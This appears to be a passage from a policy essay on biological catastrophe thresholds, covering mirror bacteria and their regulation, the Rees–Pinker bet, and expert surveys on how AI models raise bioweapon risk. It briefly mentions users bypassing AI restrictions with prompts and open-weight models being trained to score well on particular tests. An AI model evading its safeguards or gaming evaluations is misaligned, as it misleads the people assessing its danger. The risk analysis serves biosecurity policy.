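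Laboratory work is only one of the steps towards mass harm. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They judged a human-caused outbreak only twice as likely given that result. The two figures would be consistent if novices accounted for about a quarter of the present risk, since multiplying that quarter by five would double the total.

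An outbreak would become a global catastrophe only if the organism spread widely and efforts to contain it failed. Montague considers whether it would spread widely by far the hardest thing to establish in advance. Suppose a perfect trial showed that AI raised a novice's chance of success in the laboratory from 5 per cent to exactly 10 per cent. If the chance that the resulting organism caused a global catastrophe could be anything from one in ten to one in a million, the novice's overall chance of causing one would still be uncertain by a factor of 100,000.

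## Mirror bacteria: a threshold discussed before anyone can cross it

Biologists have also been debating a capability threshold for mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life.

Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. In nature, DNA is right-handed and the amino acids that form proteins are left-handed (Stanford University, 2024). A mirror bacterium would have the same parts as an ordinary one, each with the opposite handedness. Ordinary bacteria could not evolve into mirror bacteria, because a partly reversed cell would not work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, compared such a gradual change to making a country switch the side of the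 road it drives on one car at a time. A laboratory might one day reverse all the parts at once.

Some biologists used to find the idea attractive, partly because they thought it was safe. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life would not interact with other life, so scientists could experiment on it in isolation. By 2019 the US National Science Foundation was funding work towards mirror cells. Smith says no immunologists or ecologists were present when the idea for that project came up.

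### The warning of December 2024

Church and several others who had worked towards mirror bacteria were among the 38 scientists who later warned against making them. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argued that mirror bacteria would be dangerous because they would fail to interact with other life. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist, compared the problem to a left glove that won't fit a right hand in *Scientific American* (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). An immune system that could not recognise the invader's molecules might respond too weakly to stop an infection.

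The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria in huge numbers could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not eat them. Mirror bacteria might therefore spread through soil and water like an invasive species, and people, animals and plants could catch them from their surroundings. People could be exposed even if mirror bacteria stayed uncommon. Smith says that a person inhales about a million bacteria a day, so if only 1 per cent were mirror bacteria, everyone would inhale about 10,000 of them.

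The evidence for this is indirect. In experiments, mirror proteins do not reliably provoke antibodies. Smith says that when children are born with one disorder that impairs a single part of the immune system, about 30 per cent die before they are two. He expects mirror bacteria to evade several parts at once. The effect on plants is harder to predict because plants rely more on physical barriers.

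Adamala and colleagues, most of whom were sceptical at first, concluded that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. One of them, the biochemist Michael Kay, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that they did not have enough information to estimate the risk definitively. Even Smith, who calls this the worst biological threat he has seen anyone describe, thinks people could probably protect small populations and enough food for humanity to survive. His worst case would far exceed Bostrom's measure of devastation but would not necessarily cause extinction.

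### First creation and later access

Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports the same range and a cost of about $500 million, while Smith puts the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. Church has suggested that mirror bacteria could be created within a couple of years. Smith doubts that the usual range allows for AI, although he expects trial and error in the laboratory to limit how much AI would help.

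A group like Aum Shinrikyo, which had millions of dollars to spend, could not afford a project of that size. Some private individuals could, since Sotos counted 2,755 people with at least 1 billion dollars. But a billionaire would also have to recruit scarce specialists, and according to Smith, everyone who had publicly wanted to make mirror life now opposes it.

The difficulty would fall sharply once a first mirror bacterium existed. Its makers could design it to depend on a substance not found in nature, so that it would die outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues warn that removing such a safeguard would be comparatively easy, and according to the article in *Think Global Health*, it would take only moderate training in molecular biology. Other laboratories could repeat the original work, and they would know from the start that it was possible, just as the physicists at Livermore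 knew that a nuclear bomb could be built.

There are therefore two thresholds. The first is when a large, well-funded effort creates mirror bacteria, perhaps in the 2030s or later. The second is when a small group becomes able to do so, which would happen later. The estimate of 10 to 30 years does not include the time between the two.

The interval depends on how the group gets the organism. Suppose creating the organism for the first time costs 500 million dollars, the cost of repeating it halves every two years, and a small group can afford 500,000 dollars. The group would have to wait about 20 years to make it. If the group could steal a living sample, or if a member worked in a laboratory that had one, it might not have to wait at all.

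*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND report by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), argues that the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment and defence become impossible. This is the main reason for acting before anyone creates mirror bacteria. The report identifies few reliable warning signs that would let governments wait and adapt. Some existing antibiotics would probably work against mirror bacteria, but nobody could give them every day to all the animals and plants in a rainforest.

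Smith adds that scientists could resume work on mirror bacteria if research showed they were harmless, but could not withdraw a published method that turned out to be dangerous. The case for a pause holds even for someone who doubts the warning. Suppose there is only a one-in-ten chance that mirror bacteria would be as dangerous as feared, and a one-in-five chance that someone would release them or let them escape within 50 years of their creation. Making them would then carry a 2 per cent chance of a global catastrophe. Adamala and colleagues see little benefit to justify this risk, because chemists can make the useful mirror molecules in other ways.

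### Doubts about the danger and the timetable

In September 2025 the US National Academies held a two-day workshop on the subject at the request of Smith's organisation. The published record, *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026), lists points that individual speakers made and does not claim a consensus. The microbiologist Karl Thompson said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking and that views on it varied. Speakers asked whether mirror organisms could survive in nature, how well they would compete for food and whether predators would really ignore them.

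Two speakers raised the problem of survivorship bias. Everything biologists know about how bacteria live in the wild comes from species that succeeded there, but the fossil record is full of organisms that did not, and a mirror bacterium might also fail. Smith replied that it could be an exact reflection of a hardy species already adapted to life on Earth. He accepted that it would probably grow somewhat more slowly than the original, because some nutrients would have the wrong handedness for it. The two sides disagree about whether freedom from viruses and predators would make up for poorer food, and nobody has measured either effect in an ecosystem.

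Other speakers doubted the timetable and described the remaining engineering problems as significant. Nicholas Adams, who co-chaired the workshop, suggested that natural barriers might limit progress towards a self-replicating mirror organism.

Doubts about feasibility are a weak objection to a ban on making mirror bacteria, because banning something impossible would do almost no harm. Doubts about the danger matter more, but only if mirror bacteria would be useful. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* argues that they offer exciting opportunities and that discussion has concentrated on their dangers. Smith has heard of one main practical use, making large mirror molecules, and is unsure what anyone would need those molecules for. Restrictions would mostly hinder research that stops well short of creating a living cell.

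### Which research to forbid

Mirror molecules resist the enzymes that break down ordinary ones, and they tend not to provoke an immune response, so a drug made of them could last longer in the body. The same properties would make a mirror bacterium dangerous, but mirror molecules cannot reproduce or evolve on their own. Both the speakers at the National Academies workshop and the scientists who issued the warning saw large benefits and few risks in work on mirror molecules.

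Adamala and colleagues proposed that nobody should make a mirror organism, even one with built-in safeguards, and that funders should refuse to support research with that aim. They would also forbid the production of a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They recommended no new restrictions on other mirror molecules and wanted most research on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness to continue.

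The hard cases are projects that go beyond a single mirror molecule but stop short of a complete set of a cell's components. Researchers in the United States and China want to make one complex component of mirror cells because it might help to manufacture drugs. The component would be harmless by itself, but nobody knows how much closer making it would bring researchers to a living mirror cell. One speaker at the workshop suggested making this component as a possible red line. Another thought it was too early to choose any measures for reducing the risk.

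Smith favours drawing the line some distance before the danger. He points to the editing of human embryos, where a norm let scientists go right up to the forbidden step and did not stop everyone from taking it. If the line comes earlier, someone can cross it without immediately causing the harm, and others have time to respond. But an earlier line also forbids more useful research, and evidence alone cannot settle how much to give up. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by former members of the US government's advisory board on biosecurity, says that in earlier disputes over pathogens, well-meaning and informed people often failed to agree because they valued the risks and benefits differently.

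### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

Several official bodies took up the warning within a year. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* lists many of their meetings and reports, and Smith describes what some of them concluded.

| Date | Body | Position | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Expert meeting called by the UK Government Office for Science | The creation of mirror life should be prevented | No |
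| February 2025 | Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers, after a meeting at Asilomar, California | No mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks | No |
| September 2025 | Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety | Endorsed the 2024 recommendations | No |
| 2025 | UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | A precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells | No |
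| July 2026 | US government | No federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms | Yes, for federally funded research |

The American rule is a footnote in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It counts creating mirror organisms as one way of making a biological agent more harmful. Institutions that break the policy can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, and does not mention mirror genomes or any other precursor.

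It also does not ban privately funded work. Universities that receive federal money for the life sciences must report such work, but the policy only encourages institutions that receive none to adopt similar controls. This is a serious gap if creating the first mirror bacteria would cost 500 million dollars and a private funder could pay. The policy says officials will consider further rules, including legislation.

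CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology thinks the policy's broad categories will hamper the country's response to outbreaks. The society's complaint concerns pathogen research in general. The ban on mirror organisms is much narrower, and may have been easier to accept because so few scientists still want to make them.

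Kalra and colleagues are less sure that restraint will last. They think some scientists might make mirror life anyway because they reject the warning or believe they can control the risks, and that a government might imagine it could control mirror life as a weapon. They want the United States to commit never to make mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying. They also want it to work with China in particular, because a ban among allies alone could start the competition it was meant to prevent.

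### Judging a danger that nobody can safely test

The British expert meeting recorded that many of the risks would remain unknown unless mirror life was created. Even if a laboratory made one mirror bacterium and found it weak, that would not show that mirror bacteria in general are safe, because the warning concerns a whole class of organisms. Releasing mirror bacteria into the wild would be a real test, but if the warning is right, nobody could undo the release.

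Researchers can still test parts of the argument without making a mirror cell. For example, they can expose immune cells to mirror molecules, or put ordinary bacteria in a mirror-image environment, which by symmetry gives the same result as putting mirror bacteria in an ordinary one. According to Smith, existing results suggest that mirror compounds poison ordinary bacteria only at higher concentrations than those usually found in nature or in blood. Such experiments could strengthen or weaken particular steps of the argument, but they could not reproduce an ecosystem.

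The rest depends on expert judgement, which has already changed once. Specialists who knew how to build cells thought mirror life would be safe, and many changed their minds after working with immunologists and ecologists. The later judgement deserves more trust because it drew on the relevant fields, but the change also shows how much an early threshold can depend on who is asked. The 38 authors are not a sample of scientific opinion, and the fact that they raised no decisive objection is weaker evidence than a successful test. Anthropic also gave "cannot rule out" as its reason for stronger safeguards in 2025, but it could go on testing its model.

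Publicity could attract people who want to use mirror bacteria to cause harm. Aum's leader knew of American warnings about bioterrorism, so such warnings can reach apocalyptic groups. Smith says those who wrote the warning about mirror life thought hard about this risk and decided to publish because well-meaning researchers were otherwise on course to make mirror life. Kalra and colleagues consider secrecy impossible in any case, because the materials and skills are available around the world.

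The two thresholds make the decision to publish easier to defend. In 2024 no small group could act on the idea, and the scientists who might have made the first organism could still change their plans. But the warning will remain public, and it would become more useful to an attacker if someone created mirror bacteria anyway. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found that few people outside specialist circles had heard of the subject, and it advises governments to explain it openly but choose analogies with care. Smith's comparison to a world in which people could catch Ebola from trees conveys the danger quickly, but it could also make mirror bacteria sound like a proven weapon to someone looking for one.

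## A bet and an expert survey: two ways of tracking the threshold over time

The estimate that mirror bacteria are 10 to 30 years away is too loose for anyone to call wrong for a long time. A forecast is easier to check if it names an event and a deadline. In 2017 Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, bet $400 against a forecast of this kind by Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, published a survey that asked for the probability of a similar disaster in a single year.

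### The Rees–Pinker bet

Rees and Pinker used Long Bets, a website that records long-term predictions and gives the winnings to charity. Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event", with the casualties falling "within a six month period starting no later than Dec 31" 2020 (Long Now Foundation, *12 long bets and predictions about 02020*, 2020). By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. An event that began on the last day of 2020 would have had until the middle of 2021 to reach a million casualties.

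Ostertag (2020), in *Better Long*, quotes the rule for counting casualties. The count would be the highest figure given by any of three health bodies and would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, so a million casualties could mean far fewer than a million deaths. Even a million deaths would be a tenth of the lower limit for a global catastrophe.

Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He worried about terrorist groups, but also about "individual weirdos" with the outlook of people who write computer viruses. He expected governments to enforce rules on biotechnology about as well as they enforce drug laws.

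Pinker replied that an extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened is unlikely to happen. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a pathogen. He also thought that public debate distorts people's sense of the odds, because pessimists seem responsible and optimists seem naive. In a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), Pinker argues that complex plots usually fail through mishaps, incompetence, defection or surveillance. Rees answers that one success would be too many if the damage spread around the world.

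In terms of Sotos's model, Rees argued mainly from the large number of capable people, and Pinker mainly from the small chance that any of them would act. The bet could test only these two factors together, so even if nothing happened, Rees could still be right that a million people had the means.

The website's terms also limited what the bet could show. Both sides must put up the same stake, as Gwern explains in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, so someone who thought the chance of a disaster was 1 per cent and someone who thought it was 40 per cent would both have taken Pinker's side. If no disaster happened, that would favour the first estimate over the second by only 1.65 to one (0.99 divided by 0.6). Rees's taking the bet also doesn't show that he thought a disaster more likely than not, since he "fervently hoped to lose" and the money would go to charity anyway.

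### How COVID-19 made the bet impossible to settle

COVID-19 easily exceeded the size the bet required. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, there were at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. But the bet excluded natural pandemics. Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if the virus had come from a laboratory, and nobody could establish whether it had.

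In the first week of January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner, but he and Rees agreed to wait for better evidence. In 2022 they adopted a rule based on a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Rees would win if at least two of 11 listed public health agencies stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Fewer than two did, so Pinker won.

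Ridley, who favours the laboratory explanation, objects that most of the agencies had no reason to take a position. One of them, Public Health England, no longer existed. Under the rule, their silence counted in Pinker's favour as much as a finding that the virus was natural would have.

By then, both men leaned towards the answer that would have made Rees the winner. Rees told Ridley that the odds had shifted towards a laboratory origin, and Pinker, though uncertain, put the probability at 0.6. In *Betting men* (Pinker, 2024), a letter to *The Spectator*, Pinker called the original bet too vague to settle and accepted that his victory did not resolve the scientific question. However, 23 members of a World Health Organization advisory group have since written that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, though they are not certain (*COVID’s origins*, republished by the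 University of Nebraska Medical Center).

Rees and Pinker specified how many casualties were required, when they had to occur and who would count them, but not who would decide what caused them. The complete threshold in the first section has the same gap, because someone could observe all the harm without knowing whether a group caused it. A disaster that kills millions would get far more attention than Aum Shinrikyo's early releases did, but a government that might be to blame would also have more reason to hide evidence.

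### Accidents and attacks as evidence

If investigators had proved that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, Rees would have won, but the event would not have supported his fear of lone individuals. It would have involved trained scientists at an established institute, with legitimate supplies and no wish to hurt anyone. It would have shown those who doubt it that laboratory work could start a pandemic, but very little about whether five people in a rented building could do the same.

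The risk of an accident depends on how many laboratories handle dangerous organisms and how carefully they work. If a hundred laboratories each had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic, the total risk would be about 1 per cent a year, even if nobody wanted one. The risk of an attack depends on how many people have both the means and the desire to carry one out. The remedies also differ, because better protective equipment does not stop a scientist who intends to release a pathogen, and checks on orders of synthetic DNA do little to prevent leaks from laboratories entitled to their samples.

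Rees and Pinker could have made two bets, one on accidents and one on attacks, with a named panel to judge the cause and a refund if the panel couldn't decide. A result in either bet would have been much easier to interpret, though neither would have shown how COVID-19 began.

### The 2025 survey

Unlike a bet, which produces a winner, a survey can ask for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports answers from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. More than half the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 per cent had a doctorate.

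The institute asked experts to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change in 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a specified ability by early 2026, and whether safeguards would reduce the risk. The table gives the median answers to four of these questions.

| Scenario | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
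|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and compulsory checks by DNA suppliers | 0.4% |

A risk of 0.3 per cent a year means one such epidemic every 333 years on average, and 1.5 per cent means one every 67 years. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

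The second and third rows are in an odd order. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, far more people would be able to make it, whereas a high score on a test might enable nobody. Yet the median risk is slightly higher for the test, at 1.5 per cent compared with 1.25 per cent. Medians of answers to separate questions need not be consistent, but the odd order is a reason not to read much into so small a difference. The evidence is better for the broader finding that experts thought some abilities would multiply the risk several times.

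The safeguards in the last row are demanding. Developers would have to keep their leading models closed and stop users from using prompts to bypass their restrictions. Major economies would have to make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. The experts thought these measures would remove most of the added risk, but the scenario assumes that no equally capable open-weight model is available.

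### A marker passed five years early

The ability in the second row served as a marker, an observable event that would give forecasters reason to raise their estimates. It was measured with the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with 57 virologists. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test as 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems. To meet the marker, an AI model had to do as well as the best of five teams of virologists.

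Most participants expected this after 2030. The institute and SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI models probably also had a second ability in the survey by then, giving good answers to long questions about biological threats. Anthropic reports that its Claude models went from below the level of leading experts on the virology test to comfortably above it within a year.

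There has been no known human-caused epidemic of the specified size since then, but this is almost no evidence against the higher estimate. The chance of reaching December 2026 without one was 97.5 per cent if the risk has been 1.5 per cent a year since April 2025, and 99.5 per cent if it has been 0.3 per cent. It would take about 190 years without such an epidemic for that outcome to be ten times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one.

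It is also unclear whether forecasters should have moved to 1.5 per cent when the marker was passed. Those who expected the ability after 2030 had to imagine it arriving by early 2026, and they may have assumed that AI would advance just as fast in everything else. The ability did arrive early, but laboratory work had not become easier to the same degree. In Active Site's trial, models of about the same age made no clear difference to novices. The test had measured whether a model could answer a virologist's question, but novices in a laboratory often don't know what to ask.

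The institute's next survey suggests that forecasters did not treat the marker as decisive. Its 77 participants were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, and they first answered after o3 had matched the top team. They estimated the probability of a slightly broader event, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or caused a trillion dollars of damage. Their median was 0.3 per cent, the same as the earlier experts had given with no assumption about AI. The panels differed, so this does not prove that anyone ignored their own earlier forecast. But anyone who had planned to tighten safeguards once the marker was passed would have found that experts' estimate of the risk was no higher than before.

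### The 2026 follow-up

The second survey also asked participants to predict the results of Active Site's trial, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check some of their answers. The median forecaster expected 12 per cent of novices to complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27 per cent with AI. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. Forecasters in the first survey had underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise, whereas those in the second overestimated AI's usefulness in the laboratory, so adjusting for the first error would have made the second worse.

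The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8 and 16 per cent. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off at 30 and 40 per cent, although the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that people who have practised a technique for years forget how hard it was to learn.

Sixty-five of the participants answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They expected 7 per cent of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. A new trial could therefore show fairly soon whether they have again underestimated the speed of progress.

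Participants' forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the first round, a quarter of participants put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference, far larger than the fivefold effect of the virology marker. The range narrowed considerably in the second round, but participants had by then seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some of the new agreement may come from people moving towards the group.

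The institute counts accidental as well as deliberate releases, so its question has the same ambiguity that the word "bioerror" gives Rees's prediction. A participant who feared careless laboratories and one who feared terrorists could both answer 0.3 per cent, but only the second would have much reason to change that estimate after learning how AI affects novices.

Other surveys show how much the definition matters. In the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. According to InternetUA's *Axios назвало найбільший страх розробників ШІ* (2026), 272 researchers surveyed by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would have catastrophic results by 2030 at 12 per cent, 40 times the first group's figure for that year. But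 the second survey defined a catastrophe as any event that killed more than a million people or did more than 100 billion dollars' worth of damage, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. The gap may be largely due to the different questions the two groups were answering, rather than to disagreement about the danger.

### Indicators that can be watched continually

Surveys take months, so analysts also watch quantities that change more often. Unlike the falling-IQ rule, these have real data behind them.

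The oldest measure is the cost of tools. Rees and Pinker cite the price of reading a human genome, which fell from 3 billion dollars for the first draft to under 1,000 dollars by 2021. That is a three-million-fold drop in about 20 years, with the price halving roughly every 11 months. Nobody thinks the danger from small groups rose three-million-fold in the same period. The price covers only reading DNA, and leaves out the cost of building an organism, the skill to keep it alive and the knowledge of which organism would spread.

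Software for designing biological molecules has improved too. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that RFdiffusion3, an open-source protein-design tool that the University of Washington released in December 2025, is about ten times as fast as its predecessor. The experts NTI consulted still described the period as one of refinement more than fundamental change. Speed is easy to track, but a tenfold gain matters only if slow design was what held an attacker back, which was not the case for Aum Shinrikyo.

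Test scores are quicker to obtain, since a company can run the virology test on a new model as soon as it is ready. They measure knowledge and advice well. But once models beat every team of experts, the test can't show whether a later model is more dangerous, so testers have to replace it with a harder one and lose the comparison with earlier years. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Reuel, Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that judging risk requires both a sound account of how AI would help an attacker and a reliable way to test that account. A test score alone provides neither. The UK AI Security Institute's finding of a nearly fivefold effect on non-experts' written procedures is closer to the danger, because it measures what people produce with a model's help, but it doesn't test laboratory work either.

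The third indicator is the delay before the abilities of the leading closed models appear in open-weight ones. Analysts can measure it by comparing the dates when a closed model and an open-weight model first reached the same test score. The best open-weight models are currently some months behind. If the delay is eight months, governments and DNA suppliers have about eight months to prepare after a worrying ability first appears, because until then most attackers would have to get past a company's filters to use it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) warns that open models are improving rapidly, but notes that developers of leading models are much more likely to have the computing power to create something new.

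An average delay can be misleading because an open-weight model might catch up quickly in mathematics but slowly in virology, or because its developers might have trained it to do well on the particular tests that analysts use. The measure also depends on what the leading companies choose to release. If they hold back their best models, as Anthropic has done with its Mythos models, each new ability appears publicly later and the delay looks shorter, even though open-weight developers have not sped up. A short delay is alarming only if the ability is dangerous, so any weakness in the test used to assess that ability is also a weakness in the measure.

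All three indicators track the means to destroy civilisation, so none would change if a new apocalyptic movement began to recruit biologists or if governments closed half the gaps in their defences.

### Forecasts that can hardly be scored

Weather forecasters improve because they find out every day whether it rained. Someone who forecasts an epidemic with 100,000 deaths gets one result a year, and it is nearly always the same. In the second survey, the middle half of estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent. A year without an epidemic is only 1.01 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one, so it would take 230 such years for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by ten to one. A single epidemic would favour the higher estimate by 200 to one, but that evidence would come too late for the forecast to serve as a warning.

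Forecasters can get more practice on milder events. The Biosecurity Forecasting Group's *Join our next forecasting round* announces a tournament of 25 questions on topics such as measles, cholera, avian influenza and new WHO emergency declarations, with forecasts due by 15 September 2026. The questions have public answers, so participants can learn how well their confidence matches their accuracy. But nearly all of them are about natural disease, so doing well doesn't show that a forecaster can predict what terrorists will do.

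A more relevant forecast followed a laboratory accident in Siberia in October 2026. A technician had died, apparently of plague, and *Top Forecasters On The Plague* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the forecasting group Sentinel's estimate of a 0.7 per cent chance of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the following 12 months. The estimate came with a range of 0.1 to 2 per cent, which may reflect either members' individual answers or their uncertainty. Anyone can check the outcome after a year, but the toll will probably not exceed 1,000, and that result would hardly help show whether 0.1 or 2 per cent was the better estimate. A toll of 1,000 is also only a hundredth of the one in the institute's surveys.

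Another approach is to give more weight to people who do well on questions that can be scored. The institute picked out the 15 participants who had best predicted the results of Active Site's trial. Their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak in 2028 was 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for all participants, and it fell to 0.10 per cent once they knew the results. This is mild evidence for a lower figure. But even in this group, the middle half of initial estimates ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent, a factor of more than 70. People who are good at predicting what novices will do in a laboratory may not be good at predicting how many people would try to start an epidemic, or how far it would spread.

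AI models can forecast far more often than people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard on which several leading models estimate catastrophic risks, including biological ones, every week. The best models now approach superforecasters' accuracy on questions whose outcomes become known. Rare catastrophes provide too few outcomes to check forecasts by either models or people, and agreement among models could easily be mistaken for knowledge. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared models' answers to a question about AI with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90 per cent of models' answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for the researchers. Newer models agreed with one another even more closely. Because models learn from much of the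 same text, they may share the same mistakes, which averaging the answers of more models would not remove.
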